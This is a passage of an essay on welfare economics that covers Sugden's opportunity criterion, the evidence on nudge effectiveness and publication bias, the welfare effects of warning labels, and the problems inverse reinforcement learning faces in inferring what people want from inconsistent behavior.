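In his response to the comments on his book, Sugden explains the appeal of the criterion with the analogy of someone aged 30 choosing a pension plan. At 70 or 80 she may want to take a world cruise, pay for care if she has dementia, help her children buy homes or leave money to rehome stray dogs. She can't know which of these will matter to her, but she doesn't need to know in order to want a larger pension. A financial adviser can tell her that, other things being equal, a larger pension is in her interest, without judging what matters in her life. Sugden wants economists to advise citizens in the same way.

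The analogy works because anyone with £25,000 a year can buy whatever £20,000 would buy. But a larger pension usually means saving more now, so other things aren't equal. A plan that takes 8 percent of her pay gives her more to spend at 70 and less at 30 than a plan that takes 3 percent. Neither plan gives her everything the other does, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

When someone makes a series of choices, Sugden counts the chance to change her mind as an opportunity too, even if it costs her money. Suppose a woman buys a coat for £100 in the morning and sells it for £80 in the evening. She has lost £20 and has no coat. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022), a critique of the approach, quotes Sugden's view that such a person can still say she has "done what she wanted to do, when she wanted to do it."

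### Extending the criterion to markets

In a market, what one person can buy depends on what others choose to sell. Sugden therefore adds a criterion for groups, which he calls interactive opportunity. Roughly, people should be able to make any voluntary trade with one another that they might want.

Suppose Anna owns apples, Ben owns bread, and a loaf trades for two apples in the market. Each can already trade at that rate without the other. If Ben gave up a loaf for one apple, he would get less than he could in the market, and if Anna gave three apples for a loaf, she would give up more than she had to. So any swap between them is either already open to both in the market or worse for one of them than trading there.

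Sugden shows that the same holds for every group in a competitive equilibrium, where everyone trades at the same prices and the amounts people want to buy match the amounts others want to sell. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. If the government banned the sale of bread, Anna and Ben would lose a swap they might want, with nothing plainly better in its place, and the economy would fail the test. Sugden's slogan is that people in a market that passes the test can get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, when they want it and are willing to pay for it.

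A change that expands trade can still leave some individuals with fewer options. Suppose Anna and Ben's economy opens to a neighbor with plenty of bread, and the price of a loaf falls to one apple. By Sugden's measure, interactive opportunity has increased, but Ben can now buy fewer apples with his bread. Sugden accepts this and argues that markets cannot be fair, because people's opportunities depend on other people's choices.

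A contractarian still has to explain to Ben why he should agree to the system. Sugden answers that each person must be able to expect a share of the benefits that markets create. This typically requires some social insurance, but markets couldn't work if it covered every undeserved loss. Fumagalli reports that Sunstein finds it hard to identify any social institution that everyone has an interest in accepting. Ben can see that counter B has more dishes than counter A, but he has to take the long-run benefits of trade partly on trust.

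### People who want to tie their own hands

Some people want fewer options. A smoker may want shops to refuse to sell her cigarettes, and a gambler may want casinos to turn him away. Schubert (2015) objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that Sugden's standard assumes that people unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint.

Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's own future options. His "responsible agent" regards whatever she will want later as her own preference, even if she would now like it to be different. Schubert reads this as unconditional endorsement of one's future preferences and thinks it makes the account incomplete.

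Sugden, in a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, calls this reading misleading. A person who leaves a decision to her future self can still think hard when the time comes, or cultivate better tastes in the meantime. In 2018, Malte Dold and Schubert still described such an agent as "a faceless being that stumbles through life," driven by whatever tastes it picks up. Sugden's reply adds that the question for public policy is whether the state should enforce what a person wanted yesterday against what she wants today. Markets can't reliably do this. A casino may agree to turn the gambler away, but another casino can make money by letting him in, so his plan may work only if the law forbids some voluntary transactions.

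Schubert would ask instead whether institutions let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies by comparing a supermarket that stocks everything you normally buy with a shop that sells a few esoteric products you have never tried. Most people doing their weekly shopping would care more about getting what they want than about acquiring new tastes.

This is a good reply to Schubert's alternative, but it doesn't help the gambler. Sugden grants that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for them. He maintains that these cases are exceptional, though in 2021 he conceded that his skepticism about how often people admit to self-control problems was "perhaps too casual." Fumagalli thinks people often restrict their own options.

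The snack experiment in Amsterdam shows why it is hard to judge how common the problem is. Some workers switched from fruit to something unhealthy, but we don't know whether they would have wanted the researchers to hold them to their first orders. Sugden complains that his critics spend too much time on people who want to be constrained and too little on the many who are merely inconsistent.

Even so, the gambler is a problem for the opportunity criterion, because he understands his own interests and they include having fewer options. He is much less of a problem for contractarianism, because an economist advising him can recommend a register that bars those who sign it from every casino. He wants this himself, and the register binds nobody who hasn't signed. Sugden could therefore give up the claim that more options are always better and still refuse to overrule people for their own good.

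### Options that confuse or trap people

Extra options can also harm people who never asked for fewer. Schubert cites an experiment in which shoppers at a supermarket tasting booth were less likely to buy jam when the booth offered 24 kinds than when it offered six. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated the result, and that Walmart and Amazon could hardly have succeeded by offering enormous ranges if choice put customers off. Their success is good evidence that people like to shop where there is a lot to choose from, but weaker evidence that they choose well there.

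More options can also hurt people by changing what others do. Suppose two fishermen share a lake, and a rule limits each to one day's fishing a week, which earns each of them £100. Without the rule, if only one man fishes a second day, he earns £130 and the other earns £40. If both do, they deplete the stock and earn £60 each. Each man earns more by fishing the second day whatever the other does, so both do it and end up poorer than under the rule. Fumagalli raises cases like this as an objection, but Sugden never claimed that the individual criterion covers them, and the fishermen would have good reason to agree to the limit.

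A more awkward problem, raised by Bernheim, is that the options people have may differ from the options they think they have. If Joe never notices the soup on counter B, it is unclear whether adding it gave him an opportunity. An economist who counts only the options Joe notices has to study his attention, as behavioral welfare economists do. If she counts every option, a seller could hide a good tariff in the small print and still claim credit for providing it.

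### How much the criterion leaves unranked

Most real policies remove some options and add others, and the criterion can't rank the resulting sets of options. Crettez (2023), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, treats this as a central difficulty in applying Sugden's approach. Counting options doesn't solve it, because ten nearly identical biscuits don't obviously give Joe more opportunity than a biscuit and a bowl of soup. It is also hard to say how different two dishes are without knowing what people care about, and Fumagalli argues that this brings back the preferences Sugden wanted to do without.

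Sugden has suggested that real income, meaning what a person's money will buy, is a good enough measure of opportunity where markets are competitive. Fumagalli replies that markets often aren't competitive.

In his defense of behavioral welfare economics, Bernheim lists the approach's limitations and suspects that Sugden's criterion will discriminate between policies as poorly as P*, the rule that ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Sugden answers that P* has difficulty when a person's choices conflict, whereas his criterion doesn't use people's choices at all. This is true, but it also means that the criterion couldn't rank the counters however consistently Joe chose. If he always took salad over any other dish, P* would rank it above the cake, and a planner could infer that counter C suits him better than counter A.

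Bernheim also points out that an economy either passes Sugden's market test or fails it, so the test is little help in choosing between two economies that both fail. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension under which interactive opportunity increases if groups gain trades without losing any. Removing a trade barrier between two competitive economies then counts as an improvement, but the extension can't rank the many reforms that add some trades and remove others.

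Thoma doubts that economists need to stop ranking outcomes altogether. She agrees that people often lack complete latent preferences, but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives that objection. She also sees no clear evidence that Sugden's criterion would be more useful, since it leaves gaps too. However, she asks a question that could help his case. If economists should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, why not also defer to people who are wrong about how to get what they want?

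### Is voluntary exchange enough?

Sunstein disagrees with Sugden's starting point. He thinks the kind of life people are able to have matters most, and that mutual agreement doesn't by itself justify a deal, for instance if one party was misinformed or biased. He also argues that contractarianism in political philosophy rests on entirely different grounds from enthusiasm for private contracts. John Rawls, for example, asked what principles people would agree to if they set aside morally irrelevant facts about themselves. Someone could accept Rawls's theory and still want the state to regulate payday loans.

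Sugden replies that he is telling citizens what is in their interests, much as the financial adviser tells her client to prefer the larger pension. He isn't claiming that voluntary exchange is the ultimate source of moral value. How the client spends the pension may matter a great deal morally, but that isn't the adviser's concern. On this view, opportunity comes before welfare because people use their options to pursue whatever they think matters.

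This reply explains his position, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that economists should take the adviser's role. A citizen might also want more than a set of options, and say, "I know I'm bad at this, so tell me which loans people like me regret."

In *Sugden's community of advantage*, Brennan and Kliemt also question whether Sugden can avoid the view from nowhere without making substantive assumptions of his own. They distinguish what people want as voters from what they want as shoppers. The residents of a small town might vote to keep out a hypermarket and then shop there if it opened. Sugden says that his advice is for people as shoppers and that neither set of preferences has more authority. But if neither has more authority, a contractarian who wants each resident's agreement has to address residents as voters as well as shoppers.

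### What a public authority may do

Sugden's approach leaves governments plenty to do. He accepts rules against cartels and monopolies, and some rules against needlessly complicated prices, which might help the households that pick the wrong energy tariff. He also follows Buchanan in supporting public goods, such as parks, when the people who benefit are willing to share the cost.

He even allows some policies that correct mistakes, provided the people who make the mistakes recognize them. The economist must first tell citizens about an error they are prone to, and then show that, if they accept this, the policy serves their interests. For example, most people will admit they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance. They could reasonably approve of a regulator who decides which clauses matter most and makes insurers display them prominently.

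Sunstein supports rules that require carmakers to meet average standards of fuel economy, partly because buyers pay too little attention to running costs even when the car has a label showing them. In his words, such mandates "give people what they really want – but fail to choose." Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves believe that they are neglecting the label. Unless they do, he thinks, a contractarian has no argument for the mandate on these grounds. (Pollution is a different matter, since it harms other people.)

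Some buyers will probably admit that they ignore running costs, while others will say that they read the label and wanted the bigger engine anyway. A clearer label helps the first group and does the second almost no harm, but a mandate may take away the car the second group wanted. Sugden doesn't deny an elected government's right to impose the mandate if voters support it, but the government couldn't honestly tell a buyer who wanted the bigger engine that it was acting on his own judgment of what is good for him.

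## Whether nudges change behavior and make people better off

A clearer fuel economy label is a safe policy if, as predicted, it helps buyers who ignore running costs and does almost no harm to anyone else. That prediction could be wrong, because the label may change nobody's choice, or it may change the choices of people who were already choosing well. Researchers have run hundreds of studies on whether nudges change behavior, but far fewer on whether they change the behavior of people who were choosing badly.

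### How large is the average effect?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If savings follow a bell curve, a nudge with d = 0.43 would lead about 67 percent of nudged people to save more than the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the nudge had no effect.

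Mertens and colleagues also found what they called moderate publication bias. Suppose forty teams test a reminder that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about one team will get a significant result in the hoped-for direction by luck, and if only that team publishes, readers will conclude that the reminder works. Small studies make the problem worse because their results are significant only when the estimated effect happens to be large.

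Two groups reanalyzed the data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged the results of many statistical models of the bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Their estimate was 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three separate corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. (Readers who remember this reply as finding an effect of zero are remembering the lowest of the three.)

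The title of Maier and colleagues' paper overstates their results. For all nudges together, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the data favored a real effect by about three to one. The results also differ by type of nudge.

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise estimates only |
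|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges and moderate for assistance nudges. The evidence on structure nudges is inconclusive, with plausible average effects ranging from zero to about 0.4 or 0.5.

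### What an average near zero can hide

In September 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack published *What is the Effect of Nudging?* on Replication Index, objecting to both reanalyses. In the corrected models, the estimated true effect varies widely from study to study, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in another, so many nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero. Schimmack argues by analogy that if apples kept people healthy and oranges made them ill, the average effect of fruit might be zero, but it would be foolish to conclude that fruit does nothing.

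He also questions the estimate of zero because it depends on the models' assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. About 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive, and these look like the right half of a bell curve centered near zero. The models therefore treat the left half as missing, made up of nudges that backfired and that nobody reported. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

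This seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that the corrected average applies to every nudge. Schimmack's alternative figures are less useful to a planner. He calculates that among nudges whose true effect is positive, the average effect is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But that average would be positive even if the true effects of all nudges formed a bell curve centered on zero. A planner deciding whether to send a letter doesn't know in advance which nudges work, so she can't restrict herself to those.

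Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, compare nudges to a hypothetical sleeping pill whose effects vary as much. The pill adds an average of eight minutes of sleep a night, but a given patient might gain 108 minutes or lose 92.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers measured the outcome. The largest effect in the data, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers ate more, but those who finished the dish all got the same score. This made the standard deviation unusually small, and dividing by it made d unusually large. For calories eaten over the whole meal, d was about 0.80. Serving people more food also may not be a nudge. The behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada think that studies this different should not be averaged, with or without a correction.

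### Trials with no missing results

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided having to guess at missing results by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units," teams that test behavioral ideas for government agencies. One unit works with the federal government and the other mostly with cities. Most of their nudges were letters, emails or similar messages, such as a postcard encouraging residents to repair homes that violated the housing code.

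Across 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted from 17.2 percent to about 18.6 percent, an average gain of 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable papers from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points.

Much of the gap seems to come from small samples and selective publication. The typical nudged group had 484 people in the journal papers and 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal study could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, and DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this selection reduces their journal average to 3.2 points, though with wide uncertainty. *Meaningless Means #2*, by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2022), found that dropping a single doubtful study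 lowered the uncorrected average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

The nudges also differed. Academics more often delivered them in person, which may work better than a letter but is hard to do for thousands of people.

DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the government results before seeing them. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual 1.4, although people who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95. An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having, because changing the wording of a letter costs an agency almost nothing. But these trials provide little evidence about cafeterias or pension plans. Only one trial changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos left it out to keep the nudges comparable.

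### Why the corrections disagree

Later reviews have not settled how large the average effect of nudges is. In 2025, Hu and colleagues pooled fourteen earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.27. Averaging across models of publication bias gave 0.29, but correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects gave 0.004.

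*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of correction in a reanalysis of 144 estimates of how well households and individuals can be persuaded to recycle, save energy or drive less without being paid. The correction reduced the average effect from a modest improvement of 0.09 to zero, and the data favored zero over any other value by more than sixty to one. However, almost all the weight in that result fell on a model that links larger effects to smaller studies. Without models of this type, the average was 0.06 and the evidence favored neither zero nor a nonzero effect.

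These corrections adjust for publication bias, which makes small studies look more successful. But small studies can also find larger effects because they test more intensive interventions. A team that visits people at home will reach fewer people than a team that sends emails, but it may persuade a larger share of them. A correction that treats the whole difference as bias will then remove some real effects.

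Hardaker and colleagues' headline estimate also covers much more than nudges, including information campaigns and public appeals. The corrected average for the 11 estimates they classify as nudges is 0.17, with a plausible range from zero to 0.45, which is too uncertain to support either side.

Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan of analysis before they see the data, offer a check that doesn't depend on these models. Szaszi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies that found an average effect of 0.23, about half the figure that started the dispute. Preregistration makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result, but it doesn't guarantee that studies with disappointing results get published. The average nudge probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the early reviews suggested.

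### Defaults, at first and later

Defaults have the best record of any nudge. In one meta-analysis that Szaszi and colleagues discuss, the large majority of studies found that people moved toward the default. About 17 percent found no effect, and 3.5 percent found that people moved away from it. Even when a default works, the size of its effect can vary a lot. When researchers ran the same experiment on 11 groups of participants, the default had a significant effect in ten, but the effect size (d) ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

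In one of the failures, fewer patients turned up for a colonoscopy when a letter gave them an appointment than when they had to book their own. A patient can ignore an appointment by staying at home, whereas a worker who ignores a pension form stays in the plan.

Pension defaults have a large effect on enrollment, but a planner who wants people to have more money in retirement also needs to know what happens to their savings afterward. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied this in nine American workplace plans in *Smaller than We Thought?*. Many workers left their employer within a few years, some before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Where the plan raised contributions automatically each year, many workers opted out of the increases.

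After allowing for all this, Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrollment raises saving by 0.6 percent of income in the long run, and that automatic contribution increases add another 0.3 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, that is $300 and $150 a year. Someone who had seen only the enrollment figures would probably have expected much larger gains.

The extra saving does not necessarily make the worker better off. A young employee with expensive credit card debt, for instance, might do better to pay it off first.

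### Two buyers

Suppose, then, that a nudge does change behavior in the direction the planner intended. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, show how it can still leave people worse off. In their model, a person buys a product if

v + γ + τ > p

where v is what the product is really worth to her, γ is her bias, τ is the effect of the nudge on what she is willing to pay, and p is the price. A positive γ means that she overvalues the product, perhaps because she doesn't think about her health. A warning label is supposed to make τ negative and so cancel some of the bias. If she buys, her gain is v − p, whatever she believed at the time.

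For example, a sugary drink might cost $2 to buy and $2 to make, so the seller neither gains nor loses from a sale. One buyer doesn't think about her health and mostly ignores warning labels. The other already thinks about his health a lot, and the label alarms him.

| | Inattentive buyer | Careful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| True value, v | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Bias, γ | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of the label, τ | −0.2 | −0.5 |
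| Willing to pay without the label | 2.5 (buys) | 2.3 (buys) |
| Willing to pay with the label | 2.3 (buys) | 1.8 (doesn't buy) |
| Gain without the label | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gain with the label | −0.5 | 0 |

The label halves purchases, which a health department would probably announce as a success, but it also raises the two buyers' combined loss from 0.2 to 0.5. The careful buyer gives up a drink that was worth more than its price to him, while the inattentive buyer still buys one that isn't worth its price to her.

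Now suppose a different label lowers the inattentive buyer's willingness to pay by 0.6 and doesn't affect the careful buyer. Only the careful buyer still buys, so purchases again fall by half, but this time the two buyers' combined gain rises from −0.2 to 0.3. A researcher who recorded only sales would find the same effect for both labels.

The inattentive buyer's response is plausible, since someone who ignores her health has little reason to read a health warning. Still, the calculation requires a value for v, which economists can't observe directly. They have to decide what counts as bias before they can say the drink was worth only $1.50. Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, so v may not exist for him.

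### Why the spread matters

With many buyers, the loss from bias rises with the square of each person's remaining distortion, γ + τ, just as doubling the valuation gap in the compound-interest experiment quadrupled the expected loss. If sellers charge what the product costs them and there is no tax, the total loss is proportional to

(average of γ + τ)² + variance of γ + τ

The variance measures how much the distortion differs between people. If two people each overvalue a drink by $1, the average is 1 and the variance is 0, so the sum is 1. If one overvalues it by $2 and the other values it correctly, the average is still 1, but the variance is also 1, so the sum is 2. A nudge can therefore reduce the average distortion and still do harm if people respond to it differently enough.

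A nudge can also do good without changing average behavior. Suppose two-thirds of shoppers overvalue a snack by $1 because they underestimate its calories, and one-third undervalue it by $1 because they overestimate them. An accurate calorie count halves the first group's mistake and eliminates the second group's. The average amount people will pay doesn't change, so the nudge would show an effect of about zero in a meta-analysis, even though the loss from these mistakes falls by five-sixths.

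A nudge that only corrects mistakes can still cause problems when a tax already offsets them. If everyone overvalues a drink by $1, a $1 tax makes everyone buy exactly when they should. Suppose the government then adds a label that fully corrects the mistake for half of them. That half still pay the tax, so they pass up some drinks that are worth more to them than they cost to make. Lowering the tax to 50 cents helps these people but lets the others buy too much, so no single tax is right for both groups.

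Something similar happens when supply is fixed, as with seats in a theater. If everyone overvalues a seat by the same amount, the price rises, but the seats still go to the people who value the play most. If a nudge corrects this error in only some people, some seats go instead to people who value the play less but still overvalue the seats.

In most markets, both supply and price change somewhat. If sellers pass on 80 percent of a tax to buyers, a label that lowers what people will pay by $1 also lowers the price by about 20 cents, so drinks become cheaper for people who ignored the label. Allcott and colleagues point out that this fits awkwardly with the definition of a nudge as something that leaves economic incentives mostly unchanged.

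### Labels on cars

Allcott and colleagues tested labels in two online experiments. The figures here come from the 2024 revision of their working paper, and the published article has the same general conclusion.

In the car experiment, 1,267 American drivers imagined leasing a new sedan. The researchers asked what they would pay each year for several models if gas were free. They then subtracted the driver's gas costs from each answer, using his mileage and local gas price, to calculate what each car should be worth to him. The drivers then chose between a car that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30, at various prices. Finally, they chose again, and this time most of them saw one of four fuel economy labels. Drivers earned more if their choices matched the values implied by their earlier answers.

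The less efficient car cost the average driver about $304 a year more in gas. Drivers overvalued it by $135 on average, as if they had overlooked 44 percent of that difference. Burning the extra gas also did about $50 of damage to the climate.

The labels lowered what drivers would pay for the less efficient car by an average of $59 a year, about a third of the combined distortion. But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174. To separate the labels' effects from inconsistency in drivers' answers, the researchers compared how answers changed between rounds with the changes among drivers who saw no label in either round. The labels didn't detectably work better on drivers who were more biased or whose driving did more damage. Even a label with the driver's own fuel costs didn't clearly do better than the others.

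In the model, the average shift was worth $4.36 per car per year and the uneven response cost $4.43, so the labels' net benefit was close to zero. If a tax had already corrected the average mistake, only the cost of the uneven response would remain. The same problem could arise when a government combines labels with strict fuel economy standards. Once the standards are about right, a label may mostly add noise to people's choices.

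Nobody leased a car, and drivers could earn at most $10 from their choices. The measure of bias also assumes that people can say what a car would be worth to them if gas were free. However, it is based on drivers' own answers and their own gas bills, which brings it closer to "as judged by themselves" than most such measures.

### Labels on drinks

The drink experiment used real drinks but needed stronger assumptions. The researchers recruited 2,619 people through Facebook and had them choose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and similarly flavored sugar-free drinks. About a fifth of participants received a pack they had chosen. In the second round, participants saw an enlarged nutrition table, a stop sign with a health warning, a graphic warning or no label.

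To estimate bias, the researchers gave people a nutrition quiz and asked whether they drank soda more often than they should. They counted a person as unbiased if she knew as much as a dietitian and answered "not at all." By this measure, people overvalued a sugary 12-pack by $2.56 on average, and drinking it imposed another $1.22 of health costs on others. Together these come to about 95 percent of the $4 price. These figures are much more open to dispute than those for gas, because the measure counts someone who did badly on the quiz as biased even if she would drink just as much soda after a course in nutrition.

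The labels lowered what people would pay for the sugary pack by 43 cents on average, about 11 percent of the estimated distortion. The more biased people were, the less they responded. The graphic warning reduced demand most overall, but its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too much soda was just over a third as large as its effect on everyone else. Conti and colleagues mention research in which people responded more to a nudge when it steered them toward something they already wanted, but the graphic warning seems to have had the least effect on the people who most wanted to cut down.

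The estimates imply that without a tax, the labels raised welfare by about 10 cents per choice, because the average distortion was so large that even poorly targeted labels helped. They also imply that with the best possible tax already in place, the labels would lower welfare by about 7 cents per choice.

These sums leave out how people feel about the labels. In answer to a hypothetical question, participants said they would pay, on average, about $2 to have the nutrition table on a 12-pack and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. The most common reason people gave for disliking a label was that it made them feel bad. If one counts these feelings, the nutrition table produces a large gain and the graphic warning a large loss, even though the graphic warning changed behavior more.

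Most differences between individual labels are too uncertain to support a ranking. Allcott and colleagues also doubt that their exact numbers would hold in a shop, where people have more options and distractions. They expect the broader finding to hold, since a shop gives people more reasons to differ in how they respond to the same label. That seems plausible, but confirming it would take a study that tracks individual shoppers before and after a label appears.

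### Home energy reports

Some utilities mail customers a report that compares their energy use with their neighbors'. Evaluations usually subtract the cost of printing and postage from the value of the energy saved. This leaves out the discomfort and guilt that the reports can cause. Someone who turns down the heating has a lower bill but a colder house, and someone else may feel guilty about the comparison without using any less energy.

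Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tried to include these costs by having recipients choose between further reports and various sums of money. A household's choices presumably show whether it expects to benefit from more reports, since it could give up money either to receive them or to stop them. They concluded that the reports made people better off overall, but that the usual method overstated the gain by a factor of five.

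This approach lets people judge the nudge for themselves, which few evaluations do. It works best for nudges that people have already experienced and can describe accurately. A household that misjudges how much the reports help it save will also misjudge how much the reports are worth.

Because households valued the reports so differently, Allcott and Kessler also used machine learning to predict which households should get them. They estimated that sending the reports only where the predicted benefit justified it would more than double the gain. AI could personalize nudges in this way for many more decisions, but it would have to predict how much people benefit rather than how much they change their behavior. The households that cut their energy use most may include some that are uncomfortably cold and would prefer to stop getting the reports.

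## How machines infer wants from inconsistent behavior

A utility company that wants to mail energy reports only to the households that benefit from them has to know what households want. The easiest evidence to get is their behavior, which computers can record in large amounts. Engineers who build programs to learn people's goals from their behavior face the same problem as economists who purify preferences. Because the engineers have to write their assumptions into a program, it is easier to see how much the results depend on those assumptions.

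### From behavior to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, with the reward for each outcome given as a number. In chess, an engineer can set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write down a reward for a pleasant drive home. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what people do and estimates the reward they seem to be pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists who study sequences of choices had independently developed very similar mathematics.

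The program needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and rarely make big mistakes. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing an option a is proportional to e^Q(a), where Q(a) is what the option is worth to the person, including whatever it leads to later. If a diner takes fruit on 73 days out of 100 and cake on the other 27, the program calculates

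Q(fruit) − Q(cake) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

If she took fruit on 88 days, the difference would be about 2. Economists use the same formula without assuming that anybody makes mistakes. They suppose that when the diner chose cake, she had good reasons that an observer couldn't see.

In what Rawat and Rust believe is the method's largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

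But noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes, and Joe consistently takes whichever dish is in front. If the director puts fruit in front on 73 days out of 100, a program that ignores the layout will infer that Joe prefers fruit. If she then puts cake in front more often, it will infer that he prefers cake, even though only the layout has changed.

Behavior can be ambiguous even when people make no mistakes. A driver who passes a park every morning may like the park or may just be taking the quickest road, and which it is might affect whether she switches when a faster road opens. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if a person is rational, watching her in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify her reward, up to a constant.

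### Four explanations of Joe

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that isn't given in advance how rational a person is. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward, or what he wants, and p is the planner, which turns his wants into actions and contains all his biases. The program observes only the resulting policy, which is what he does in each situation, and many different pairs produce the same policy.

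| What Joe wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever is in front | Perfectly |
| To avoid whatever is in front | He always picks what is worst by his own standards |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed habit of taking the front dish |
| Fruit | Sensibly, except that a prominent display overpowers him |

All four Joes take the front dish every day. The first two illustrate a general rule. If (p, R) fits someone's behavior, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel out. (−p, −R) describes a person who wants the exact opposite and gets everything exactly wrong.

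More data can't separate these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, and each explanation predicts all of it correctly. They also show that whatever the program does on the person's behalf, some reward it hasn't ruled out would make that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation of Joe's behavior has to contain enough information to predict it. Given a program that predicts his behavior, an engineer needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three explanations. For instance, she can define Joe's reward as 1 for whatever he does and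 0 for everything else.

A libertarian paternalist would probably favor the fourth explanation, but for a real person it would take much more code. It would have to specify which displays affect him, by how much, and what he would want without them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Occam's razor therefore favors explanations that nobody believes. It also can't distinguish an explanation from its opposite, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program.

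Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their results about the simple explanations hold in any programming language that can express a few basic steps briefly. They only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, but this is plausible given how long philosophers and economists have looked for a simple explanation that is also sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Joe has a reward and show that his behavior doesn't reveal it, whereas Infante and colleagues doubt that he has a complete ranking at all. If Infante and colleagues are right, the program will still produce an estimate, and its users may not be able to tell from the output that the estimate doesn't match any ranking Joe has.

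### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

People often agree about what someone else wants. Nobody watching Joe order would think that he hates every dish he picks. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them, and argue that a program will need some too.

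Engineers can start from noisy rationality and add particular biases. Some programs estimate a person's impatience and her preferences together. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to limits on people's attention. Suppose a diner sometimes reaches past the cake for fruit but never past the fruit for cake. A program that allows for the display's influence can infer that she prefers fruit. It would learn much less about Joe, who never reaches past anything. The inference about the diner is sound only if the engineers were right to treat the display as a distraction, which is the same judgment economists make when they call something a frame.

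Another approach is to assume that we know what people want in one setting and infer their beliefs from their behavior there. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, then inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Few decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior to decide. To check this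 in a human Alice, a scientist would have to know what her brain activity means.

Asking a person what she wants may not give a reliable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with details as small as question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. A woman who tries three routes to a new job before settling on one may seem to enjoy variety, when she is only finding out which is fastest.

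### When the model of error is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for the most common models, even a small flaw in the model can cause a large error in the estimated reward.

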